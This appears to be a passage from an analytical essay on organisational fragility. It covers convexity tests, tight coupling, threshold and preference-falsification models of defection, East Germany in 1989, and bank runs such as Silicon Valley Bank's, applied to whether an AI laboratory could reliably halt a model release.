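The test compares the average of the two outer outcomes with the middle one. Suppose a firm loses 1 unit when its revenue falls by 10%, 3 units when it falls by 20%, and 9 units when it falls by 30%. The average of the outer losses is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the middle loss is 3, so H = 5 − 3 = 2. Harm is accelerating, because going from a 10% fall to a 20% fall adds 2 units of loss, while going from 20% to 30% adds 6. If the losses had been 1, 3 and 5, H would have been zero.

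The result also shows that being wrong about the size of a shock can leave a planner with too little in reserve. A planner who thinks that falls of 10% and 30% are equally likely might prepare for the average fall of 20% and set aside 3 units, but her average loss would be 5 units.

When f measures something good, such as a bank's capital, the sign reverses, so a negative H means fragility. Taleb and colleagues applied the test to a model of 12 large American banks in a scenario of almost no economic growth for five years. One bank ended with core capital worth 1.639% of its risk-weighted assets. With slightly better growth it would have had 2.835%, and with slightly worse growth 0.373%. H is therefore (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639 = −0.035, which indicates very mild fragility.

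The same bank looked much more fragile when several things went wrong together. Taleb and colleagues varied credit growth, credit losses and income one at a time, using a larger step, and the three values of H added up to about −0.67. When they varied all three at once, H was −2.147, more than three times that sum. This supports the claim that weaknesses compound, at least for a modelled bank.

The test can also change which institution looks most worrying. In the standard stress test, one bank ranked ninth of the 12 for damage because its capital ratio fell by only 2.8 percentage points, but the same bank ranked fourth for fragility to the combined shocks. Another bank, whose ratio fell by 15 points, ranked second for damage but only tenth for fragility. A regulator who was confident about the size of the coming shock would worry more about the bank that lost 15 points, but one who feared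 that the shock might be larger than planned should also closely examine the bank that lost 2.8.

Taleb and colleagues argue that H can be useful even if the model behind it is poor. A misprinted tape measure gives the wrong height for a child, but it still shows whether the child is growing. H is useful in this way only if the model's errors all run in the same direction, and it may miss acceleration if the model leaves out the cause.

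H also describes only the range that the planner tests. Imagine a laboratory that takes in 100 units a month and has fixed payments of 90. It has no shortfall if revenue stays level or falls by 10%, and a shortfall of 10 if revenue falls by 20%. Around the 10% fall, H = (0 + 10)/2 − 0 = 5, which correctly shows that the laboratory's margin runs out there. Falls of 20%, 30% and 40% produce shortfalls of 10, 20 and 30, so H around the 30% fall is zero even though the laboratory is losing 20 units a month. The planner should therefore try several sizes of shock and look at the losses as well as H.

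### Tight coupling

H can show that harm accelerates, but not why. One cause is tight coupling, the term the sociologist Charles Perrow used in *Normal Accidents* (1984) for parts of a system depending on one another so closely that nobody can intervene between one failure and the next. In such a system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, there is usually only one way to get the result, and there is little spare time, stock or staff. A university is loosely coupled, since its historians can go on teaching while the chemistry building is closed.

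Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply failed because maintenance workers had left its valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and reduced the emergency cooling. Each fault would have been manageable on its own. Perrow called systems complex when their parts can interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot immediately see. He argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have such accidents, however careful the staff are.

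Perrow also thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two incompatible kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, because they can see what is happening, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there is no time for discussion. Taleb's remedy of keeping spares, as the body keeps a second kidney, does not fully solve the problem, because, as Perrow warned, safety devices and backups add parts that can interact in new ways.

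Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, disagreed that accidents were inevitable. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which run dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers direct routine work, but when flying is intense, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop operations on the deck. Crews train constantly, and several people watch the same task. If the researchers are right, an organisation can combine central rules with local judgement by switching between them.

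Accident records do not easily settle the disagreement. Perrow expected these accidents to be rare, so a long safe period does not refute him, and the Berkeley group deliberately chose organisations that had succeeded. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for near misses instead. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin then set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better.

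An AI laboratory has less opportunity than an aircraft carrier to become reliable through practice. Carrier crews repeat the same operations many times a day, while a laboratory may release a few major models a year, each with abilities its staff have not handled before. The laboratory can still copy the carrier's rule that many people may stop an operation. If a plan depends on a laboratory halting releases, centralisation is dangerous when only one person can order a halt, but much less so when only one person can authorise a release.

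### Questions for a laboratory or a firm

Nobody has shown that the five markers predict failure among companies, so a planner should not turn a count of them into a probability. They are more useful for finding specific weaknesses that she can then match with a shock.

**Who can make decisions if the leader is gone?** Iran took eight days to replace its supreme leader in 2026. Venezuela's supreme court ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to take over President Maduro's powers on the day he was captured. But she was the only replacement Venezuela had ready. Caraota Digital's *¿Quién se queda a cargo en ausencia de Delcy Rodríguez?* reports that 313 days later she had still not appointed a vice-president, so nobody had clear authority to stand in for her when she travelled.

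At a laboratory, the planner can list who has the authority to order a halt and who has the technical access to carry it out. She can then cross out the chief executive, then the deputy, and see who remains on both lists. She can also check whether the laboratory has ever replaced its chief executive through an ordinary procedure. If a founder has never handed over power, the succession rules are untested, which is the closest equivalent to a country with little political change.

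**How many suppliers and funders are there?** A count can mislead because one supplier or funder may matter far more than the rest. Economists correct for this by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If three funders provide 70, 20 and 10% of a laboratory's money, the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the laboratory has the equivalent of about 1.9 equal funders. The planner should also check what each supplier and funder depends on, going back a step or two. Two cloud companies that buy their chips from the same manufacturer offer little protection against a chip shortage, and two investors whose wealth depends on the same shares may both withdraw in the same week.

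The planner needs to know the amounts and dates of the laboratory's fixed payments, such as debt repayments, wages and long contracts for computing power, and which of them it could postpone. A payment due in ten days is more dangerous than the same payment due in a year. A laboratory that takes in 100 units a month and must pay out 90 could lose a customer worth 8 units a month, or a funder worth 8, and still pay its bills. If it lost both, it would be 6 units short every month, which a planner who examined each loss separately would miss.

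The planner should look at the last shock the organisation survived and check above all whether the function the plan relies on continued. If a laboratory kept its customers through a week-long computing outage but suspended its safety tests to free machines for customer work, that is evidence the tests would stop again.

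## Estimating whether members will stay

A planner can list who is authorised to order a halt at a laboratory and who has the access to carry it out, but the list is useful only if those people are still at work and willing to obey. A government depends on its soldiers and officials in the same way. Most people are influenced by their colleagues when deciding whether to stay. An engineer who would never resign by herself might do so once half her team had gone, so the planner has to estimate how people will respond to one another as well as what each of them thinks.

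### A crowd of one hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), offers a simple way to estimate whether members will stay. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before he will too, because at that point the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for him. Granovetter mostly writes about riots, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applies the idea to strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

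In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

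Two workforces with almost identical opinions can therefore behave in opposite ways. A planner should not conclude from a quiet office that the staff are content, or from a mass walkout that most of them had been angry for months. Average opinion is also a poor guide. If r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

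and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, was below about 12.2, at most about six people rioted. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone did. The average was 25 in both cases, but the wider spread supplied just enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing.

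Friendships change the result too. Suppose a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If they were all strangers to him, he would stay out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those 20 have joined, and he gives each friend double weight, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. At a laboratory, five resignations from one close team could affect the remaining members more than five scattered across the company.

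Real crowds are probably less delicate than Granovetter's example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the people in his example follow their thresholds exactly and would wait forever for one missing person. They simulated groups of 100 with thresholds at the critical spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When people sometimes acted a little too early or too late, the groups converged on full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained very hard to predict.

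If this carries over to real organisations, a planner can forecast the behaviour of a large workforce more easily than that of a committee of four or a small team of evaluators, but the small group often performs the function she needs. The simulated rounds also have no fixed length in real time, so a workforce that would eventually walk out may still be at work when a 60-day crisis ends.

### Private and public preference

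Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains where they might come from when it is dangerous to speak openly. A person's private preference is the one she would express in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the one she lets others see. When the two differ, she is engaging in preference falsification. This protects her from punishment and may earn her rewards, but she suffers from betraying her own view. Kuran assumes that she ignores her effect on the outcome, since one person's support hardly matters.

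Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how far she privately prefers the opposition, and let S be the share of people she expects to support it publicly. She compares

- supporting the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the social rewards from each side, which grow with the number of its supporters, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets. She then changes sides when S + x is greater than (1 − S) + (1 − x), which means when S is greater than 1 − x. If x is 0.8, her threshold is 20%, so she changes sides once she expects more than 20% of people to do so.

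Suppose everyone in the country has an x of 0.8. They all much prefer the opposition, but as long as each expects the others to stay silent, they all support the government in public and it looks unshakeable. If some event convinces them that more than a fifth of the population will come out against the government, they all change sides. Because the discontent already exists, only people's expectations of one another have to change for the government to fall, and that can happen in a day.

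Kuran measures a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expectations needed to start it. In this example, the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A sincerely popular government would have a potential of zero, but an observer in the street could not tell the two governments apart because both would have unanimous public support.

Discontent alone therefore does not bring a government down. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. He also gives some people more weight than others, counting a lieutenant stationed in the capital for more than a peasant in a remote district. In a plan that relies on a laboratory to stop a release, the few engineers who can close access to a model matter in the same way as the lieutenant.

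Even people with a strong stake in knowing whether a regime will hold can misjudge it. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April, so they apparently didn't expect the Shah to fall by then.

### East Germany in 1989

In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85% of voters had approved its single list of candidates in the municipal elections. The secret police visited people who had not voted, and citizens who watched the counts found more votes against the list than officials reported. The official figure therefore exaggerated even the support that people showed in public.

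In the summer of 1989, Hungary opened its border to the West, and East Germans began to escape through it. Others took refuge in West German embassies. *Zwanzig Jahre friedliche Revolution* (2009) recounts how growing numbers marched in Leipzig and other cities from September. Gorbachev had given up military intervention in the region, so the East German government could no longer count on Soviet tanks.

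On 7 October 1989 the East German government celebrated the state's 40th anniversary. Two days later 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, according to the German journal APuZ (2019). Police and militia stood ready but did not attack. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, lost his post on 18 October, and on 4 November 500,000 people gathered on East Berlin's Alexanderplatz. On 9 November, a month after the Leipzig march, a party spokesman wrongly announced that new travel rules applied immediately, and crowds went to the border crossings. One border officer, Harald Jäger, ignored his orders and opened the gate, according to the introduction to Major (2014), *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall*.

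Much of this fits the theory well. Each march that ended without shooting suggested to people at home that many others were discontented and that joining them was less dangerous than they had thought. In *Who were 'the people'?*, Dale quotes a protester who walked into the Leipzig crowd alone. He began to shout its slogan, quietly at first and then at the top of his voice, and felt no fear even though he saw the police.

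Kuran (1991) argues in *Now out of Never* that Eastern Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. In a 1989 survey of West Germans, who could speak freely, just 6% thought the two states would certainly reunite in the foreseeable future and 17% thought they probably would (*Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, German History in Documents and Images). Reunification is a more ambitious outcome than the fall of a government, so this is only indirect evidence of surprise.

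A simpler explanation, that protest became safer, also fits the same events. Once Soviet troops were unlikely to intervene, people who had never hidden their views from friends had more reason to march. Kuran's model can include this as a lower threshold, but concealment is then only one cause among several.

### Does the theory explain too much?

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising, because people who are hiding their views look just like contented people before it. He asks how the theory would classify Nazi Germany, where no internal uprising succeeded. Its citizens may have believed in the regime, or they may have hidden their opposition without ever getting a chance to reveal it, and the theory gives no way to tell which.

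Slee's objection is strong against anyone who infers hidden discontent from the collapse itself, but he overstates it, because some evidence exists beforehand. *Now out of Never* cites a 1983 article on how people in five Eastern European countries would have voted if they could. Communist governments also ran their own polls and kept them secret. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A foreign analyst could not have read it, but a planner assessing a laboratory may be able to ask the laboratory for its equivalent.

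Slee also doubts the assumption, made in most of these models, that joining becomes safer as more people join. A government can ignore a small protest but may feel forced to crush a large one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled up. People might join a large protest because it matters more, despite the greater danger. The Leipzig protest on 9 October could have been crushed, as the Beijing protest was four months earlier. The assumption works better for resignations, since a company can more easily punish one person who leaves than 500.

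Another complaint is that the theory makes collapse look more spontaneous than it is. Slee argues that models built from individuals give little weight to institutions, shared identity and the difficulty of establishing trust, because these are hard to simulate. The Leipzig marches followed regular Monday prayers at a church, which gave people a time and place to meet without anyone having to call a demonstration. Granovetter allows for friendships, and Kuran assumes an organised core of opposition and gives leaders the task of exposing a government's weakness, but neither explains how such organisations form or survive. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, goes further by modelling a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that opposition is widespread. In this model, the same conditions can make revolution possible or rule it out, depending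 on what people expect. For a planner, this means looking for existing organisations, such as a union, a church or a busy staff chat group, through which people could discover that others agree with them.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp complains that formal models of the East German protests lack data. He thinks surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, some of them marched because they were too optimistic, whereas Kuran's account emphasises how impossible success seemed. The surveys are weak evidence for either account because they took place after the protesters had won, and people who know how something ended tend to remember having expected it.

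Kuran answers the charge of hindsight by arguing that limited predictability is itself his finding. If people hide their views from one another, nobody can collect the information needed to predict when a revolution will happen. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), he defended this position and his prediction that revolutions will keep surprising the world. After the Arab uprisings, he wrote in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly.

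Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, is even more pessimistic. Studying Iran in 1979, he found that people acted on their best guesses about what others would do, and that these guesses changed too quickly for anyone to predict. A perfect survey of Iranians' thresholds in the spring of 1978 might have been out of date by the autumn. Better measurement of private opinion would therefore help a forecaster much less if Kurzman is right than if Kuran is.

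I̶n either case, the planner can draw a modest conclusion: public loyalty is weak evidence wherever disloyalty is costly.

### Measuring what people hide

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. A researcher who wants to measure support for a ruler divides respondents at random into two groups. She shows one group the names of three other politicians and asks each person how many they support, but not which ones. She shows the other group the same three names plus the ruler's. If the first group supports 1.1 politicians on average and the second supports 1.8, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% support the ruler. If 85% of a separate sample say they support him when asked directly, about 15 points of that support may be false.

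Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that his popularity was largely real. When they returned to the question in 2023, newer lists suggested a larger gap, but they warned that the method might have caused some of it. People may count carelessly when a list is longer, or the added name may make the others look worse by comparison. Researchers can check for this by adding a name that nobody has a reason to lie about and seeing whether the estimate is still too low.

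The protection can also fail. Someone who supports none of the four politicians would reveal that he opposes the ruler by truthfully answering "zero", so he may say "one" instead. And the method needs many respondents. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment on 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. At a laboratory with 200 staff, the margin would be about 28 points, too wide to be much use.

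Even an accurate poll would measure approval, but a planner needs to know what people will do. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023, few of the Russians who had told pollsters they approved of Putin came out to defend him.

The planner, or an outsider whom the staff trust, could ask about behaviour more directly in an anonymous survey. Each person would be asked how many colleagues would have to leave before she left too, and how many she thinks would leave after a particular shock. The answers to the first question give a rough version of F. In an invented laboratory of 100 people, 5 would leave whatever the others did, 7 more would follow once 5 had gone, 18 more once 15 had gone, and 40 more once 30 had gone. The remaining 30 would stay. Departures would stop at 12. But if a rival then hired three of the 18, the total would reach 15, and the rest of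 the 18 would follow, then the 40, bringing departures to 70.

Such surveys are least reliable for small teams and in crises, where they matter most. Members of a team of six are unlikely to believe that their answers are anonymous, and the most disaffected may not answer at all. People are also poor judges of what they would do in a crisis they have never experienced. A company that publishes only the average score omits the information the calculation needs.

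Resignations are harder to fake than survey answers. The planner should look at who left, from which team and why, since four departures from a safety team of ten mean more than forty from a sales department. If a wave of resignations is followed by a quiet period, the people most ready to leave may have gone, leaving nobody to start another wave, or those who remain may be waiting for their next payment of shares.

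How people behave when leaving suddenly becomes easy is especially informative. East Germans who left through Hungary's open border revealed discontent that the official election result had concealed. At a laboratory, leaving becomes easier when employees can sell their shares, when a contract's restrictions expire or when a rival opens an office nearby. If few people leave in the following months, that is better evidence of loyalty than a good survey score. This measure still misses unhappy people who stay because of a visa or family, and it counts people who left for more money as if they had lost faith. The young and highly skilled can move most easily, so they will be overrepresented among those who leave.

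### What keeps people in place

Pay gives people a reason to stay only while it arrives and keeps its value. Assad raised his soldiers' pay in 2024 after Aleppo had fallen, too late to give them much reason to fight. Company shares are a particularly unreliable way to keep staff, because a shock that threatens the company also reduces what they would lose by leaving. A planner can ask how much of their pay the people she relies on receive in cash, and how many months of it the institution could cover without new income.

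Belief can keep members in an organisation after their pay stops. In Kuran's model, a government's sincere supporters are the last to abandon it because they would have to lie to join the other side. Some of the Shah's supporters held out after he had fallen, at great risk to themselves. But belief is usually tied to a purpose. Evaluators who joined a laboratory to make AI safe might work through a missed payday but resign when management overrules them on a release, even though the plan depends on them at that point.

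Fear keeps people obedient only while they expect punishment, and each unpunished act of defiance weakens it, as happened in Leipzig in 1989. Fear also distorts the evidence about whether members will stay more than any other bond does, because frightened people give reassuring answers. Frightened staff may also keep quiet about a dangerous test result, so an institution can keep all its members and still stop doing its job.

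Some rulers add a rival security force to watch the army. Plotters then have to win over or defeat two organisations, and each commander has to worry that the other will stay loyal. But forces built to distrust each other may coordinate badly against an outside enemy. The arrangement may therefore protect a government from a coup but weaken it in an invasion, so a planner should ask which shock she is worried about.

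Finally, people stay when they have nowhere better to go. East Germans had an unusually good alternative, because West Germany treated them as citizens as soon as they arrived. The OpenAI employees who signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave had been offered jobs at Microsoft. The planner can find out whether anyone could hire a whole team within a fortnight, which depends on the shock. If one laboratory is in trouble, its rivals will be recruiting, but if funding dries up across the industry, unhappy staff will probably stay.

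## Testing a bank or firm against a run

A *run* is a rush to withdraw money, business or labour because people expect others to withdraw first. A depositor can leave a bank in minutes, while an engineer who wants to leave a laboratory usually finds another job first. Vulnerability to a run is easier to test for than disloyalty, because contracts usually state who may withdraw, how much and how soon.

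### A bank with one hundred depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains how a run can ruin a sound bank. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank has put the money into long-term loans. Banks cannot sell those loans quickly at a high price (Diamond, 2007, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*).

In an invented example, 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000 to borrowers, who will repay $90,000 in a year. If the bank has to sell loans today, it gets only 60 cents for each dollar it lent. A depositor can take $1,000 today or $1,050 in a year. Twenty people need their money today, and the other 80 can wait.

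If only those 20 withdraw, the bank can pay them from its cash. A year later it receives $90,000 and owes the other 80 $84,000, so they were right to wait. If all 100 try to withdraw today, the bank has its $20,000 in cash and $48,000 from selling the loans. It pays the first 68 people in the queue and the last 32 get nothing. Anyone who had waited would also have got nothing, so joining the queue was the right choice. Depositors who expect calm wait and those who expect a run withdraw, so either expectation can come true with equally good loans.

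A few extra withdrawals can cause a run on this bank. Each withdrawal beyond the first 20 forces the bank to sell loans that would have repaid $1,875. If 31 people withdraw, the 69 who wait can expect about $1,005 each, but if 32 withdraw, the remaining 68 can expect about $993 each, less than they could get by withdrawing today. In Granovetter's terms, everyone who can wait has a threshold of 32, so 12 nervous people on top of the first 20 are enough to start a run.

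If the government insures deposits and so guarantees the $1,050, depositors who can wait have no reason to withdraw. In the example, the guarantee costs nothing because the run never starts. But the model does not give the probability of a run on an uninsured bank. Diamond and Dybvig also treat runs as a cause of damage in their own right, whereas many real runs begin with bad news about the bank.

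### Short of cash or short of assets

A firm is illiquid if it cannot pay what it owes today, and insolvent if its assets are worth less than its debts. The two are harder to tell apart during a run because the value of the assets depends on whether the firm has to sell them. The bank in the example could pay everyone if it kept its loans for a year, but on the day of the run it had $68,000 to meet claims of $100,000.

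The same problem makes it hard to say when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, became insolvent. California's banking regulator, the DFPI, closed it on 10 March 2023. The DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) described SVB as financially sound before 9 March but insolvent on 10 March, because it could no longer pay its debts as they fell due. Kupiec (2023) told the US Senate that, with its assets valued at market prices, SVB was probably insolvent by early March, and that anyone could have seen this in its public reports.

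SVB's accounts partly support Kupiec's argument. According to ICAEW's *Chart of the week*, SVB planned to hold some of its bonds to maturity and valued them at $91 billion, $15 billion more than their market value. Its equity, the excess of its assets over its debts, was $16 billion, so selling the bonds would have wiped out nearly all of it. If depositors had stayed, SVB could have waited for repayment in full, and the loss would have appeared as years of poor income. A planner should therefore value a firm's assets both at market prices and as if held to maturity, and ask what would force the firm to sell.

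### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money from investors and deposited it. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, describes how SVB put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage bonds. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose. The main portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, which means that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut its value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and SVB removed hedges that would have protected it. Meanwhile, its customers were raising less money and spending more of their deposits.

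On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Managers meant this to strengthen the bank, but many depositors took it as a sign of distress. On the same day another bank, Silvergate, announced that it would liquidate.

On 9 March 2023 customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, about a quarter of SVB's $166 billion in deposits, according to the DFPI (2023). The bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million. Its managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and the regulator closed the bank that morning. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review puts the actual and expected withdrawals together at roughly 85% of deposits. In 2008 Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over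 16 days and Wachovia about $10 billion over eight, so SVB's run was more than 30 times as fast as either.

About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 limit per customer. The average at other large banks was 41%. Many of SVB's depositors were investors and start-ups in the same network, who could warn one another within minutes.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had seen many of the weaknesses but continued to give the bank some good ratings.

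| Area | Rating in August 2022 | What supervisors told the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and funding | Satisfactory | Its assumptions about emergency funding were unrealistic (November 2021) |
| Capital | Satisfactory, the highest available | Its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable" (November 2022) |
| Governance | Less than satisfactory | Its risk management was "not effective" (May 2022) |

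Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A new supervisory team had taken over in 2021 and hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory only months before. The team later planned to downgrade SVB for interest-rate risk. It also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action to make the bank fix its problems. SVB failed before either was finished. Investors weren't much more alert. On 1 March 2023, 12 stock analysts recommended buying the shares, 11 holding them and one selling.

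### The tests that SVB failed or never took

SVB failed its own tests of whether it could survive a deposit outflow. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days in August 2022 and $23 billion over 90 days in September. Managers took some steps to raise more funding. In October they also adopted assumptions that cut the bank's calculated need for cash by about $13 billion without bringing in any money. In the model, a large part of the withdrawals still came after the first month.

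SVB had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's own stress test, which estimates whether a bank would have enough capital in a severe recession. Its first was due in 2024 under rules loosened in 2018 and 2019, whereas the old rules would have required one every year from 2020. An earlier test might have improved its planning, but it would probably have missed the main danger, a rapid rise in interest rates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall and stay very low, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. CU Times' *Feds Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) found that, apart from 2013 and 2015, almost all the scenarios had involved falling short-term rates.

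SVB was also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to have enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of stress. The Federal Reserve calculates that SVB would have been about $14 billion short of the full requirement in February 2023, though it would have passed the weaker version due to apply to it later that year. The full rule would have given an earlier warning and might have forced the bank to change course, but another $14 billion would not have covered two days of withdrawals totalling more than $140 billion.

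The Federal Reserve was partly judging its own work, but its review is fairly harsh on its supervisors. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, gives a similar account of the bank's mistakes. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its own review that it is difficult to separate the causes of a single failure.

### A bank that held

Charles Schwab, an American brokerage that also owns a bank, had large unrealised losses on bonds too. Its shares fell sharply on 13 March 2023, and deposits at its bank shrank by about a tenth in the first quarter, but it stayed open. More than 80% of those deposits were insured, compared with about 6% at SVB. They belonged to millions of households, most of which had no contact with one another. Much of the money that left the bank went into Schwab's own higher-paying funds, so the company kept those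 customers. The bank borrowed to replace some of the deposits.

This comparison suggests that bond losses alone were not enough to cause a run, and that depositors also needed a reason and the means to leave together. But Schwab also had help that came too late for SVB. On 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature, another failed bank, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend to banks against the full face value of their bonds. A bank that can borrow on those terms does not have to sell its bonds at a loss, and such forced sales are what make the run in the example so destructive. Nobody knows how Schwab would have fared without these measures.

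### Arthur Andersen, a run without depositors

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It had little debt, but its income depended on clients who trusted its audits and on partners who could take those clients elsewhere. It audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* recounts that Andersen officials, who knew regulators were about to investigate Enron, had told employees to follow a policy that involved destroying documents.

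The US government announced criminal charges against Arthur Andersen on 14 March 2002. Some large clients, including Delta Air Lines, had already left, and hundreds more left before the verdict. Clients had good reason to leave early, because a conviction would bar Andersen from auditing listed companies, and its remaining clients would all need a new auditor at the same time. Partners and whole foreign offices moved to rivals. A jury convicted the firm on 15 June, and it stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August, less than six months after the charges became public.

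In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The judge's instructions had not required the jury to find that the firm's officials knew they were doing wrong, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Supreme Court overturns Arthur Andersen conviction* (2005). The court avoided directly assessing Andersen's conduct, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, so the reversal did not establish that Andersen was innocent. By then the firm was already defunct. A planner worried about criminal charges against an AI laboratory should compare how long the laboratory would need to clear its name with how long its customers would wait.

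Partnerships may be especially vulnerable to runs. Morley, in *Why Law Firms Collapse*, reviews 37 large law firms that collapsed, many of which were still profitable when they dissolved. Partners share the profits, so each one who leaves with clients reduces the pay of those who stay. If the firm later goes bankrupt, its creditors can reclaim some of what it paid partners in its last months, so those who stay longest lose most. The run usually begins with the departure of a senior partner who brings in a lot of business. Slater and Gordon, a law firm owned by outside investors, became insolvent in 2017 but kept paying its staff and restructured its debts after about two years of negotiations. Morley thinks it may be the only large law firm in the common-law world to have survived a long insolvency.

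The theory fits Andersen only in part. American law firms generally may not restrict partners from leaving, but this rule does not apply to accounting firms. Andersen also faced a ban from its main business, which few of the law firms did. Morley, who calls his review anecdotal, starts from firms that collapsed, so he cannot show how many partnerships lost a senior partner and recovered. Still, Andersen's case shows that having little debt does not protect a firm whose clients and staff can leave.

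### How supervisors build a stress test

The Federal Reserve's stress test covers American banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Officials first write a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Officials then use models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters and calculate its capital ratio, which is its capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets given more weight.

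The lowest ratio in that period determines how much extra capital the bank must hold. If a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 8.5%, its buffer is 3.5 percentage points plus an allowance for dividends. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%.

The result of a capital test depends heavily on which losses it counts. SVB's capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above its peers' average of 10%. Counting the unrealised losses on bonds it was prepared to sell would have reduced this to 10.4%, which is still comfortable. Also counting the $15 billion loss on the bonds it meant to keep would have left the bank with no capital, before any tax relief. A capital test also doesn't show whether depositors will withdraw a quarter of their money in a day.

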